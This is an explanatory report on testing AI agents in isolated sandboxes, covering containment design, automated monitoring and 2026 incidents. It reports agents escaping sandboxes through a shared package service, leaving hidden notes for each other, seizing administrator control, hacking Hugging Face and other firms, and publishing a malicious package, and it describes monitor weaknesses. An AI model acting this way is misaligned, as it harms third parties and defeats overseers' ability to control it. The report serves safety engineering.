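# Testing AI systems in isolated environments, and what leads developers to do it

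## What isolated testing is and why developers use it

Isolated-environment testing means running an AI system where its actions cannot reach real systems, people or the internet, to see what it does. Developers of the most capable models use it to find out whether a model could break into computer networks, help someone build a weapon or act against its operators' wishes, and they often switch off the model's normal protections first. A lot of money depends on the results. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, notes that risk assessments determine whether companies can deploy systems that cost billions of dollars. Test results also go into safety cases, which are written arguments, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead.

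### Why an agent is harder to test than a chatbot

A chatbot takes in text and returns text. Testers ask it questions and grade the answers, and a bad answer does little harm until someone acts on it.

An agent is an AI model that works through many steps using tools such as a command line or a browser. The model writes a command, the software around it runs the command and returns the output, and the model writes the next command, perhaps hundreds of times. These commands take effect during the test. If the task is to get into a protected computer, an agent that succeeds has broken into it, which is harmless only because the computer belongs to the testers.

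Programmers have long known how to run software they do not trust, but AI agents add some difficulties. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes them in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, its announcement of a set of free testing tools. The instructions being run come directly from the model under test, and testers cannot easily predict which tools it will need, how skilfully it will use them, or whether it will pursue goals nobody gave it. After an international joint test of agents, UK AISI advised evaluators to examine the whole sequence of steps and not only the final result, because an agent can reason its way towards something unsafe and still finish with a harmless outcome.

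### Why the safeguards come off

Safeguards are the filters, instructions and monitors that limit a model in public use. A capability evaluation tests the most a model can do. Testers often run it without safeguards, because a refusal reflects the safeguards and is very weak evidence of what the model can do.

In statistical terms, the worst behaviour testers find is a lower bound on the worst the model could do, so evaluations tend to underestimate the danger. Singapore AISI lists several ways to narrow the gap, such as testing "helpful-only" versions of a model, which haven't been trained to refuse requests, giving the model tools, or making small changes to its weights (the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves). In its view, even with these methods, current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

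Another reason for isolated testing is that safeguards fail. Singapore AISI cites a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 successful exploits against the protections of 19 AI products. To learn what happens after such a failure, a developer has to test the model without its safeguards.

Testers deliberately run a more dangerous version of the model than any customer gets, and ask it to do the most dangerous things it can. The isolated environment therefore has to prevent much of the harm that refusals and filters prevent elsewhere.

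### From restricted tools to an air gap

A sandbox is a restricted computing environment in which a system acts. The *Sandbox* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes an environment that lets potentially malicious software access only the resources it is authorised to use.

The model itself usually runs outside the sandbox. In Inspect, UK AISI's open-source framework for running evaluations, the model runs separately from the environment where its commands take effect. The technical documentation, *Sandboxing*, explains that the test software stays outside and sends work in. One of its examples has an environment for the agent and another, called "victim", that holds a text file for the agent to capture. Because the model is usually outside already, "the model escaped the sandbox" normally means that its actions reached something outside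 the sandbox, not necessarily that a copy of the model went anywhere.

Testers build sandboxes mainly from containers and virtual machines. A container is a partitioned workspace that shares the kernel, or core software, of the machine it runs on. NIST (2017) classes containers as a form of operating-system virtualisation combined with software packaging. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. According to *Isolation layers*, documentation from Docker, which sells both kinds of product, a virtual machine separates an agent from its host more strongly because containers share the host's kernel.

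An air gap is the absence of any wired or wireless network connection between a computer system and the outside. People can still move data across it by hand. TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* describes staff copying files to a USB drive and carrying them over.

These arrangements fit roughly on one scale, from the loosest to the tightest.

| Arrangement | What it closes off | What stays open |
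|---|---|---|
| Restricted tools | Functions the testers have not granted, sometimes including the running of code | Anything the granted tools can reach |
| Container | The host's own files and processes | The shared kernel, and the network unless testers limit it |
| Virtual machine | Direct use of the host's kernel | Flaws in the virtualisation software, and the network unless testers limit it |
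| Container or virtual machine with a list of permitted sites | The rest of the internet | Data sent to a permitted site |
| Container or virtual machine with its network off | Network traffic from inside the sandbox | The test software's own channel for commands and results |
| Air gap around the whole system | Every network connection to the outside | Whatever people carry across |

The scale is a simplification. UK AISI's protocol is more accurate because it treats tools, host and network as separate axes. A virtual machine with open internet access, for example, has strong host isolation but no network isolation. Testers can also combine measures to suit the test.

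For many tests of agents, the most important part of isolation is restricting network access. Outbound access is any route, direct or through another service, by which a test environment can send data outside. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, runs its tests on a system called Hawk. According to the manual page *Sandbox Network Isolation*, a Hawk sandbox has no internet access by default, and testers must opt in to either named sites or the whole internet. For cyber evaluations, METR requires the agent to stay off the public internet unless the terms of the engagement explicitly include it.

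Cutting the connection limits testing, because many realistic tasks involve looking things up or installing software. One substitute for the live internet is an offline web, made up of stored web pages and simulated services. A true air gap requires more preparation. Testers must bring in all software beforehand, and the model must also run inside the isolated environment. An outside tester who reaches the model over the developer's network connection cannot arrange that alone.

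### Other things called a sandbox

Some researchers use the word for a test in which a second AI model imitates the tools. When the agent asks to delete a file or send a payment, the second model writes what the real tool would plausibly have returned. ToolEmu, a research system from 2023, works this way. The method is cheap and fairly safe because the request never reaches a real file or bank. But the quality of the evidence depends on how accurate the imitation is, and a convincing reply from the second model does not prove that an attack would work on real software.

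Poorly imitated tools can also undermine a test by letting the model recognise that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. In the joint test of agents, UK AISI recommended realistic tasks and tools, partly to make it less likely. A real sandbox can also look artificial and create the same problem.

Unlike an isolated test environment, the EU AI Act's regulatory sandbox is a supervised legal trial. A company develops or tests a system under the supervision of a public authority, and both sides learn how the rules apply. The company might well try its product on real customers, which is close to the opposite of isolation. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026), a taxonomy of test environments, describes the regulatory sandbox's boundary as procedural and legal. The sandbox produces approvals, plans and reports, which do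 not amount to technical validation.

Singh and colleagues prefer a broad definition that includes simulators and supervised field trials, provided that the environment has a real boundary and records evidence. This suits their purpose of comparing evidence from robots, factories and software. The narrow technical sense is more useful for examining what an agent can reach, so "sandbox" without an adjective has that sense here. Singh and colleagues' caution about evidence still applies to it. Isolation mechanisms can support a claim that the system stayed inside, but a claim that it is safe to deploy needs further proof.

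### Keeping the model in and keeping thieves out

A sandbox limits what a model does, but it does not protect the model from theft. The weights are files on the developer's servers, and someone who copies them can run the model elsewhere without safeguards or a sandbox. Protecting the weights requires controlling who can log in, what data leaves the developer's network, and which employees can access the files.

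METR's January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* distinguishes three dangers. Outsiders could steal the model's weights. An AI system could pursue goals its developer did not intend, either during training or in use inside the company. The developer's own staff could also misuse the system, which neither a sandbox nor security against outsiders would necessarily prevent.

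The distinction affects which protections a developer should buy. A developer that guards its weights well against theft may still be running an agent with an open internet connection, and sandboxing that agent would not limit what a thief could do with stolen weights. Switching a model off ends the risk from its actions, but as METR notes, the risk of theft lasts as long as the developer possesses the weights. The two problems overlap in one case, when an agent tries to copy its own weights off the developer's hardware.

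### Where the idea comes from

Computer scientists were working on the problem half a century ago. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run somebody else's program without the program passing his data back to its owner. The program could leak data by leaving it in a file, for example, or hiding it in the bill. Lampson wrote that forbidding the program to call any other program would stop such leaks but was "quite impractical", because even innocuous requests to the operating system could carry information. He proposed relying on a trusted supervisor program and, where full enforcement required too many resources, accepting a limited leak. Security analysts later made sandboxes a routine tool against malware, running suspicious programs in a sealed environment and watching what they do. Malware writers responded with programs that check for signs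 of an analyst's machine and do nothing malicious if they find any.

The debate on "boxing" an AI began as speculation about machines much smarter than people. In 1993 the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge argued that confinement could not work, because a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would eventually give them "helpful advice" that set it free. Others, including Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom in 2012, studied whether people could safely use an "oracle", a machine that only answers questions. Tests on actual agents came later and were more modest. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the evaluation team that later became METR tested whether early versions could acquire resources and copy themselves, and found them ineffective at it. In 2024 Google DeepMind researchers published a set of dangerous-capability tests on the company's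 Gemini models, and UK AISI released Inspect for anyone to use. Agents were then weak enough that gaps in a sandbox seldom mattered much.

### Who runs the tests now

Developers test their own models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recently built a test called Siren to see whether its agents would leave a sandbox when tempted. The Free Press Journal's *Jensen Huang Bets On AI Agents* describes how Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox, set some tasks that an agent could not finish with the materials inside, and left useful files and passwords outside. Over 1,700 scenarios, Claude Mythos 5 left the sandbox in 25.8 per cent, and the later Mythos 5.2 in 1.6 per cent. Anthropic cautioned that these rates do not measure real-world risk, because it designed the sandboxes to make escape easy. It is now adding Siren to the tests it runs before each release.

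Government institutes also run tests. UK AISI uses its own toolkit and has helped the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the independent evaluators METR and Apollo Research adopt the sandboxing software. Several of the main testers therefore share some components, which saves work and probably spreads good practice, but a flaw in a shared component could affect all of them.

Evaluation contractors are outside firms that build or run tests for developers. When a developer hires one, the contractor may own the test environment, so the two companies have to settle who checks that it is isolated.

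Outside testers also need access to a model that its owner regards as a trade secret. Singapore AISI describes an ideal arrangement in which the evaluator cannot access the model's weights and the developer cannot see exactly which tests the evaluator runs. It judges that secure methods for this are possible but that practice lags behind.

### Who pays and who benefits

In most industries, safety testing before sale mainly protects the buyer. METR cites crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys as examples. A manufacturer that skimps on these tests endangers its own customers, who can go elsewhere. An AI model under test, however, can harm people who have never bought anything from its developer. In July 2026, for example, agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Economists use the term "externalities" for effects like this, which fall on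 people other than the decision-maker.

The developer pays for the machines and engineers' time that isolation requires, while outsiders whose computers it protects pay nothing. The developer also accepts delay and perhaps a less realistic test. In return, isolation helps protect the developer's own infrastructure, and UK AISI names accidental damage to infrastructure as the main current concern in testing agents. A developer also has reason to want a sound result before deciding on a release, and to avoid the embarrassment of an isolation failure, in which a system under test reaches something outside its intended environment.

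Publishing the results raises the same difficulty. Governments, rival developers and the people who defend computer networks can all use a report that a model has a dangerous skill, but the developer that publishes it risks bad press and gives its competitors information. METR argues that the public deserves to know what precautions a developer takes when it imposes risks on them, but that obligation doesn't explain why a developer would publish. A developer that considered only its own interests would probably spend less on isolation than the public would want, and publish less of what it found. Public attention, competition and regulation may change this, but how much is an empirical question.

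## Engineering documents: how an isolated test environment is built

A developer that agrees to pay for isolation must then decide where the agent's commands run, what they can reach, how software gets in, who monitors the agent, and what happens to the machine afterwards. Spending too little on any of these could leave a weak point, and an agent may need only one. UK AISI and OpenAI have both described their designs in some detail. OpenAI did so mostly after July 2026, when its agents left their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face.

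### Keeping the model apart from its commands

UK AISI gives security as one reason for keeping both Inspect and the model outside the sandbox, because nothing runs inside until Inspect starts the first program. After that, a program that the agent has launched can launch others.

The arrangement also lets testers keep the weights, the grading program and the correct answers outside the sandbox. An agent that takes complete control of the sandbox then gains only one temporary machine with a task on it. If testers store the answers in the sandbox for convenience, they can't easily tell whether a correct answer came from skill or from a search of the disk.

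The agent's output still has to leave the sandbox, and the test software has to read it. UK AISI expects that sandboxed agents may in future use this channel to attack Inspect's own code, and it is considering defences. OpenAI takes a similar view of its own systems, and in its post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) it extended its stronger isolation rules to software that only processes a model's output. For example, if an agent makes a spreadsheet, the program that opens it for grading should also be isolated.

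### Tools, host and network

UK AISI's sandboxing protocol describes three kinds of isolation. Tooling isolation restricts which tools the model can use and whether it can run code. Host isolation stops the model from escaping onto the machine that runs the sandbox, or from damaging it. Network isolation controls the model's contact with other systems, including the internet.

Strict limits on one axis can make up for looser ones elsewhere. An agent that can only read a few files and do arithmetic has little means of attacking its host. An agent with a command line can try anything the operating system permits, so the host and network barriers have to be much stronger. Restricting tools is usually the easiest measure, but it also rules out the most tests. UK AISI built its toolkit partly because existing products were too narrow. Some, for instance, could run Python code securely but didn't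 give the agent access to files or the internet.

The toolkit lets testers build a sandbox with any of three established products. Docker Compose sets up several containers together and is the easiest to start with. Kubernetes manages larger collections of containers, starting and stopping them as demand changes. It suits tests that imitate a more complex network. Proxmox runs virtual machines, and UK AISI offers it for high-risk evaluations.

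A program that defeats the kernel of a virtual machine has not yet reached the host. According to The Stack, a technology news site, it can then leave the sandbox only through the software that operates the virtual machine and the imitation disks and network devices that software provides. Developers can use small virtual machines, called microVMs, as sandboxes. The Stack says these make the chain of exploits needed to escape substantially harder, though not impossible. It also reports the view that developers must put secure sandboxes ahead of performance. Doing so may raise costs.

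UK AISI wants the senior person responsible for an evaluation and the technical leads to decide case by case how strongly to isolate a test, with stronger isolation for more capable models and higher stakes. In some of its own tests, the agent's task is now to escape from a sandbox. These tests need a second, stronger boundary around the sandbox, since an agent that succeeds will get through the first one.

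### Getting software in without a way out

Programmers normally download software packages from public collections on the internet. An agent that writes code will try to do the same, so testers who have cut the connection must supply the packages some other way.

Testers can install all the packages beforehand, in the disk image from which each sandbox starts. This leaves no route to exploit, but the testers have to guess which packages the agent will need. A mirror, which is a stored copy of a public collection on a machine inside the test network, gives the agent more choice. It needs no internet connection if staff update it by a separate process. A proxy is more convenient still, because it fetches each package from the internet when the agent requests it, so nothing is missing or out of date. But it also connects the agent to a machine with internet access, which the agent might exploit.

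*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI hosted a package service that sandboxed models could reach, and that the service had internet access so that it could download packages. This arrangement was convenient, but in July the agents got out through flaws in the service. The Stack points out that the sandboxes' design was not the problem, because OpenAI had deliberately given the agents access to the service.

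In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI calls such routes "transitive" paths. Its workloads had no direct internet access, but they could reach shared services, cloud infrastructure or private links that had it. To find out whether a sandbox is offline, testers therefore have to check every service it can reach, then every service those services can reach. This work is tedious, and the results can go out of date when another team adds a legitimate connection.

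### Credentials, neighbours and leftovers

A credential is a password or digital key that lets a program use a service. Even a well-isolated run may need one to fetch task files or store results. If all runs share a credential, an agent that misuses it can access every run's files, and testers cannot tell from the logs which run was responsible. Testers can avoid this by issuing each run its own credential, which works only for that run's files and expires when the run ends. They can then cancel one credential without stopping the other runs.

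When OpenAI rebuilt the package service in early July, it removed login details that had been shared among its workloads. In August it reported cutting back "standing privileges", which are rights an account holds even when it isn't using them.

Developers also run many copies of a test at once and have to keep them isolated from each other. This is partly for security, and partly because a score no longer measures what a single agent can do if that agent can read another's notes. OpenAI intends its agents to work alone in most training and evaluation, but for a fraction of tasks it turns on tools that let them delegate work and exchange messages.

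Keeping runs apart is hard because one run can pass information to another through any place where the first can write and the second can read. Testers have to check even services that aren't normally thought of as a means of communication. In OpenAI's case, runs had left messages for each other in the package service. Virtual machines on the same physical computer also share its hardware, so the most cautious arrangement gives a dangerous run its own computer, which is wasteful if the run uses only a small part of it.

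After a run, testers delete the sandbox and start the next one from a clean image. Otherwise the next agent starts with files left by the last one, along with any damage or hidden access. Services shared between runs need the same treatment, and they are easier to forget because they don't belong to any single run.

Wiping can remove something the testers would have wanted to see. When OpenAI rebuilt the package service, it also cleared the message board, which the leaders of its incident response did not know existed at the time. A sensible routine would copy the full record somewhere the agent cannot write to and keep a snapshot of the machine whenever a run ends strangely.

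### Watching a run and stopping it

If an agent can edit the records kept inside its sandbox, those records are only as trustworthy as the agent. Every command from the model passes through Inspect before it reaches the sandbox, so Inspect can keep a record outside. But that record can contain thousands of commands, too many for anyone to read as they happen.

OpenAI uses machines to do most of the reading. Its August post describes a monitor that works in stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, that it writes. Anything suspicious goes to automated investigators that use progressively more computing power. These examine the model's tool use, any available written reasoning (its "chain of thought") and the whole sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

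The monitor covers all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success) that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's 2026 models. OpenAI extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, because it thought this later model might have critical hacking abilities.

An alert is of little use unless someone has the authority to act on it. OpenAI aims to issue one within 30 minutes of concerning activity appearing in the monitoring system. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who must pause the run if they cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A large run is expensive to interrupt, and the researchers who know it best are often the ones who most want it to finish. OpenAI's rule puts the burden of proof on them rather than, as is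 usual, on a colleague who is worried about the run.

Even so, the two periods add up to an hour, which is a long time for an agent working at machine speed. OpenAI said in August that it was building tools to halt runs by workload, agent or task, and working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page. It was also adding tripwires based on deception. The classic example is a fake password, which an agent has no legitimate reason to use, so a single attempt is enough to raise the alarm.

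### OpenAI's redesigned environment

The technical report assumes that any individual workload, service or computer may already be under an agent's control, perhaps through a flaw that nobody else knows about. OpenAI therefore wants several independent controls for each security goal, so that an agent would have to defeat all of them.

The innermost control requires high-risk or untrusted code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. According to *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, the Linux version of OpenAI's sandbox puts a restricted container inside a lightweight virtual machine. The container exposes only the files and processes the task needs, such as a single folder. An agent that breaks out of the container reaches the virtual machine's kernel and still has to get past the software separating that machine from the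 physical server.

Two layers of network isolation surround the code, one at the sandbox and the other at the cluster, the large group of connected computers on which the sandboxes run. Each limits which destinations the agent can reach. If an engineer makes a mistake in one, the other should still hold, provided it doesn't contain the same mistake. OpenAI also added controls to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries. Without these controls, an agent with enough privileges could rewrite the rule that confines it.

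Supporting services are the rest of the boundary. OpenAI said it was isolating, restricting or replacing those that sandboxes can still reach. It monitors approved connections for intrusions, data leaving and unusual traffic volumes.

OpenAI's policy on web access became stricter during the autumn. Under the August plan, high-risk workloads could use only a service that supplied stored web pages, while other research could fetch live pages with case-by-case approval. On 20 September, a model in training got outside through a misconfigured network service. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI posted on 23 October, describes a training environment with no live internet access for any frontier model (the company's most advanced models).

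OpenAI replaced live internet access with an offline web, a vast, indexed set of saved pages where agents can search, follow links and practise using applications without contacting live sites. The agents still have browsers, coding environments and tools for operating a computer. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports the company's view that the live internet is unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation". OpenAI plans to keep the restriction until its safeguards improve enough to justify wider access, but has not said how much improvement that would take. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* notes that Anthropic also recently disabled live web access in its internal evaluations. A stored web is less realistic than the live one, which can affect what a test measures.

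#### Connections that remain

The redesigned environment still has some outside connections, so it is not air-gapped. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI kept them for metrics, logging and authentication (checking who or what is logging in). According to TechCentral.ie, OpenAI says complete isolation is not currently feasible because some monitoring and testing processes need external connections.

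This argument is slightly awkward because the agents might exploit the same connections that help staff watch them. It is probably right for a company whose systems are spread across cloud data centres, and a developer that cut every connection and could no longer see what its agents were doing would not obviously be safer. But "not feasible" seems to mean not feasible with OpenAI's existing infrastructure. A developer could in principle run its own logging and login systems inside the boundary.

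OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) lists network and cloud perimeters that "cut the entire cluster off from the internet". Given the October accounts, this presumably means the cluster is cut off except for approved connections.

#### Attack exercises and safety cases

IANS's *Rogue AI threat* quotes OpenAI as saying that the boundary must hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it". To test this, the company assembled teams of agents from its models with the strongest hacking skills and told them to reach the live internet, escape from their sandboxes or contact agents they were meant to be separated from. The exercise used hundreds of billions of tokens. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) adds that researchers gave the agents code and hints to guide them.

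The agents found previously unknown software flaws, ways out of virtual machines, weaknesses in most of the connected services, and unapproved channels between runs. However, according to the OpenAI statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), they found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from OpenAI's monitors.

Giving the agent hints is reasonable because an agent with inside knowledge finds more problems per hour than one without it, and the developer wants to find as many as possible to fix. But the results are a poor guide to how often an unaided agent would escape. The exercise also tests the environment only against current models, and OpenAI accepts that future models may find weaknesses these ones missed.

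OpenAI has therefore made the attacks continuous and reserved computing power for them. Another reason for continuous attacks, according to the technical report, is that environments change. A gap can open through a simple error, or through several harmless-looking changes over days or weeks that combine badly. In November OpenAI also announced that researchers from Cathedral, an outside security firm, would use its models to attack its defences. That should bring in ideas that OpenAI's own teams have not had.

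OpenAI now uses the results of the attack exercises in safety cases, which help it decide whether frontier training and evaluation can proceed. In outline, a run should begin only after the company has built the environment, attacked it, fixed what it can and argued in writing that the remaining risk is acceptable. In a safety case, unlike a checklist of controls, the developer has to explain why the controls are enough for this model with this access. The developer also judges the case, which is a weakness. OpenAI says that its internal Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions and that a committee of its foundation's board oversees them, but both bodies belong to the organisation that wants to run the test.

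By November OpenAI had also concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. It depends most on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it knows least about how a model will behave. Once a model is in wider use and needs real access to be useful, OpenAI relies more on the model's own training and on system-level controls.

### What a true air gap would add

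With an air gap, a flaw in a firewall or a package service no longer gives the AI system a route to the internet, but the developer has to move everything the test depends on to the isolated side.

An isolated test environment needs the model's weights on site, along with enough specialised chips to run the model. The login system, logging and monitors also have to be on site, including any AI models the monitors use. Outside evaluators have to either travel to the site or get the weights from the developer, which will be very reluctant to hand them over.

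Staff should scan whatever they carry in, or send it through a device that passes data only one way. Taking results out requires more care, because a results file may contain material that the agent wrote, and opening it on a connected computer gives that material a way past the air gap. A cautious developer would export only scores and short summaries in a fixed format, and keep the full records inside, where people can read them.

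Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that air-gapping AI data centres would require research teams at data centres around the world, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*. He doubted whether the added security would justify the cost and trouble.

Adler's objection is strongest for training, which occupies huge numbers of chips for long periods. Evaluating a finished model's capabilities takes far less hardware, so a developer could probably keep one small air-gapped site for its most dangerous tests and use connected data centres for everything else. The developer would still need the other defences, because much of the agent's learning, and some of its escapes, would happen in the connected data centres.

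### Rating the strength of isolation

The best-known scale for AI developers' security rates how well they protect model weights from attackers, rather than how well they isolate test environments. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the US research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the attacker each could probably stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 opportunistic professionals, and level 3 criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. Level 4 should stop the ordinary operations of leading state hacking agencies, and level 5 the top-priority operations of the most capable of those agencies. A group called the SL5 Task Force has since tried to work out what level 5 would require in practice, including much stricter isolation of the networks that hold the weights.

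Both works are about theft. Many of the measures, particularly isolated networks and tight limits on access, would also help to contain an agent. But a thief usually has to get in first, whereas an agent under test starts inside, with the testers' permission to run code.

A large model's weights are an enormous file, so a developer can greatly slow their theft by limiting how much data may leave its network each day. The same limit would hardly hinder an agent, which can send an outside computer a useful command in a few hundred characters.

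UK AISI's protocol is closer to what a rating for sandboxes would need, but its axes describe the barrier without establishing which attackers it will stop. One could borrow RAND's idea and rate a sandbox by the strongest model that has tried and failed to leave it, stating how much computing power and inside information the model had. OpenAI's attack exercises produce roughly this kind of evidence. The rating would need an expiry date, because newer models may escape a sandbox that contained last year's.

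### Choosing isolation for three tests

Suppose a developer wants to try a new model on three jobs: tidying a spreadsheet of sales figures, comparing products on shopping websites and placing an order, and breaking into a protected server with the model's safeguards off. The developer might reasonably choose the following.

| Decision | Spreadsheet | Web browsing | Hacking test |
|---|---|---|---|
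| Tools | Python and a spreadsheet library | A browser | A full command line and hacking tools |
| Host | A container, or a virtual machine for a highly capable model | A virtual machine | A container inside a virtual machine, on a computer with no other work |
| Network | None | The offline web only | A private network with only the agent and its targets |
| Software | In the disk image | In the disk image | In the disk image, plus a mirror with no outside connection |
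| Credentials | None | Invented logins for simulated shops | Only those that form part of the task |
| Monitoring | Automated | Automated, with an alert for any request beyond the offline web | Automated, with someone on duty who can stop the run |
| Approval | A standard checklist | A check that the offline web has no connection of its own | An attack exercise and a safety case |
| Afterwards | Delete the sandbox | Delete the sandbox and reset the simulated shops | Save the full record, then delete the agent's machine and every target |

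The spreadsheet task needs no network, so any attempt to open a connection is worth investigating. The developer should use invented figures, or at least remove customers' names from real data. A container is enough isolation for a weak model that is already in public use.

The choice of isolation should depend on the model as well as the task. Exame reports that the model that got outside OpenAI's environment in September was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog, a task few people would have considered dangerous. OpenAI's August rules use both criteria, applying the strictest safeguards to any work involving Astra and to all cyber-related work.

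In the shopping test, stored pages are enough while the agent is only reading, but placing an order requires a simulated shop that accepts the order and returns a believable confirmation. The agent will eventually request a page that nobody stored. The service should then return an error, because fetching the page from the live site would make the service a proxy.

Some testers will insist on live web pages, perhaps to see how the agent handles current prices. This is a different kind of test and needs separate approval, because even a request to read a page sends data to the site's operator.

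The hacking test combines a dangerous skill, instructions to attack and missing safeguards. The targets go on the same private network as the agent, and nothing on that network should also be connected to another one. The developer should also check that each task can be solved. OpenAI lists apparently impossible tasks among the causes of the July incident, because agents that could not solve them kept looking for other ways to succeed. OpenAI is now training models to report a broken task or stop safely. An air-gapped site would suit this test best, if the developer has one.

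### Designs and working systems

Engineering documents are good evidence of what a developer has decided to build, but much weaker evidence that it works. Parts of OpenAI's August report describe plans under way, such as the automatic shutdown for unanswered alerts, which a reader could easily mistake for finished defences.

Finished defences can also fail in ways that a diagram of the system would not reveal. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox its agents escaped in July. In September, after much of the redesign was under way, an automatic stop that the company expected did not happen, according to Exame.

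Outside inspection helps, but there has been little of it so far. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports on a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes.

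## Incident reports: how isolation failed in 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google acknowledged that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandbox. In most of the other cases, the sandbox had an open internet connection that nobody had noticed.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Each run had its own container with no direct internet connection, but the shared package service left a gap in the isolation.

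The trouble began two months earlier, during ordinary training. On 8 May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent could not open the linked files it needed to complete a spreadsheet, and it tried unsuccessfully to reach them through the package service. By 26 May, other agents had reached the internet through that service, helped partly by notes they had left there for each other. At about the same time, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and some unauthorized internet access.

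On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about an agent scanning OpenAI's internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that it was using the package service as a message board and to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents' heavy use then knocked the service out late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the flaw it knew about and told JFrog, the supplier. By then, two groups of staff had seen the message board, but the leaders of the July response did not know about it. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July (UTC).

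Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and took full control of at least one. They copied credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used an account and an application belonging to customers of two other companies. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected.

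OpenAI's alert on 19 July came from the agents' activity in its own internal systems, to which they had returned and where they took administrator control of a research cluster that day. Investigators connected this activity to Hugging Face on 20 July. The alert, which led OpenAI to stop the agents, came 11 days after they had returned to the internet and 54 days after the first confirmed access in May.

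OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The team that saw the first ones shouldn't be judged too harshly, since an agent leaving notes in a file store looks odd rather than dangerous. The restart on 7 July is harder to defend. Responders had just learned that agents under test had taken over a shared service, and OpenAI repaired the service without fully understanding how the agents had been using it.

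OpenAI also says the monitoring it has since installed would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitors using lessons from the incident, so the claim is weak evidence of how well they would detect a different incident.

### Tests that were never offline

Anthropic started looking through its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company found suspicious transcripts that day, stopped all its hacking tests, and had identified three incidents by the next day.

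All three incidents happened in environments built by Irregular, an evaluation contractor. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent gets a fictional scenario and must break into a machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, Claude did have access.

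- In four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, found a real company with the same name and attacked that instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
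- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The earliest of these dated from April, about three months before anyone noticed the open connection. In August, while assembling transcripts for an outside review, Anthropic found a batch that its first search had missed. Anthropic reported in a later assessment that the batch contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems. Irregular's environment may therefore have been online for seven months before anyone at either company knew.

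Irregular had also tested models from other developers. OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026) describes a model that attacked a real website because the fictional target happened to share its name. The model then found credentials and used them to operate the site. Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had hacked another company after a misconfiguration in Irregular's testing gave the model internet access. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May in Irregular's tests. Google confirmed this in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

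### A test with the internet on, and a leak in September

On 25 July UK AISI began a test with the internet switched on so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. The instructions named the simulated networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain what the agents could do on the internet. UK AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test's scope. OpenAI reports that 17 involved another lab's models and two involved its own GPT-5.6 Sol, which used real outside accounts and services to look for a way into the simulated network. UK AISI's monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

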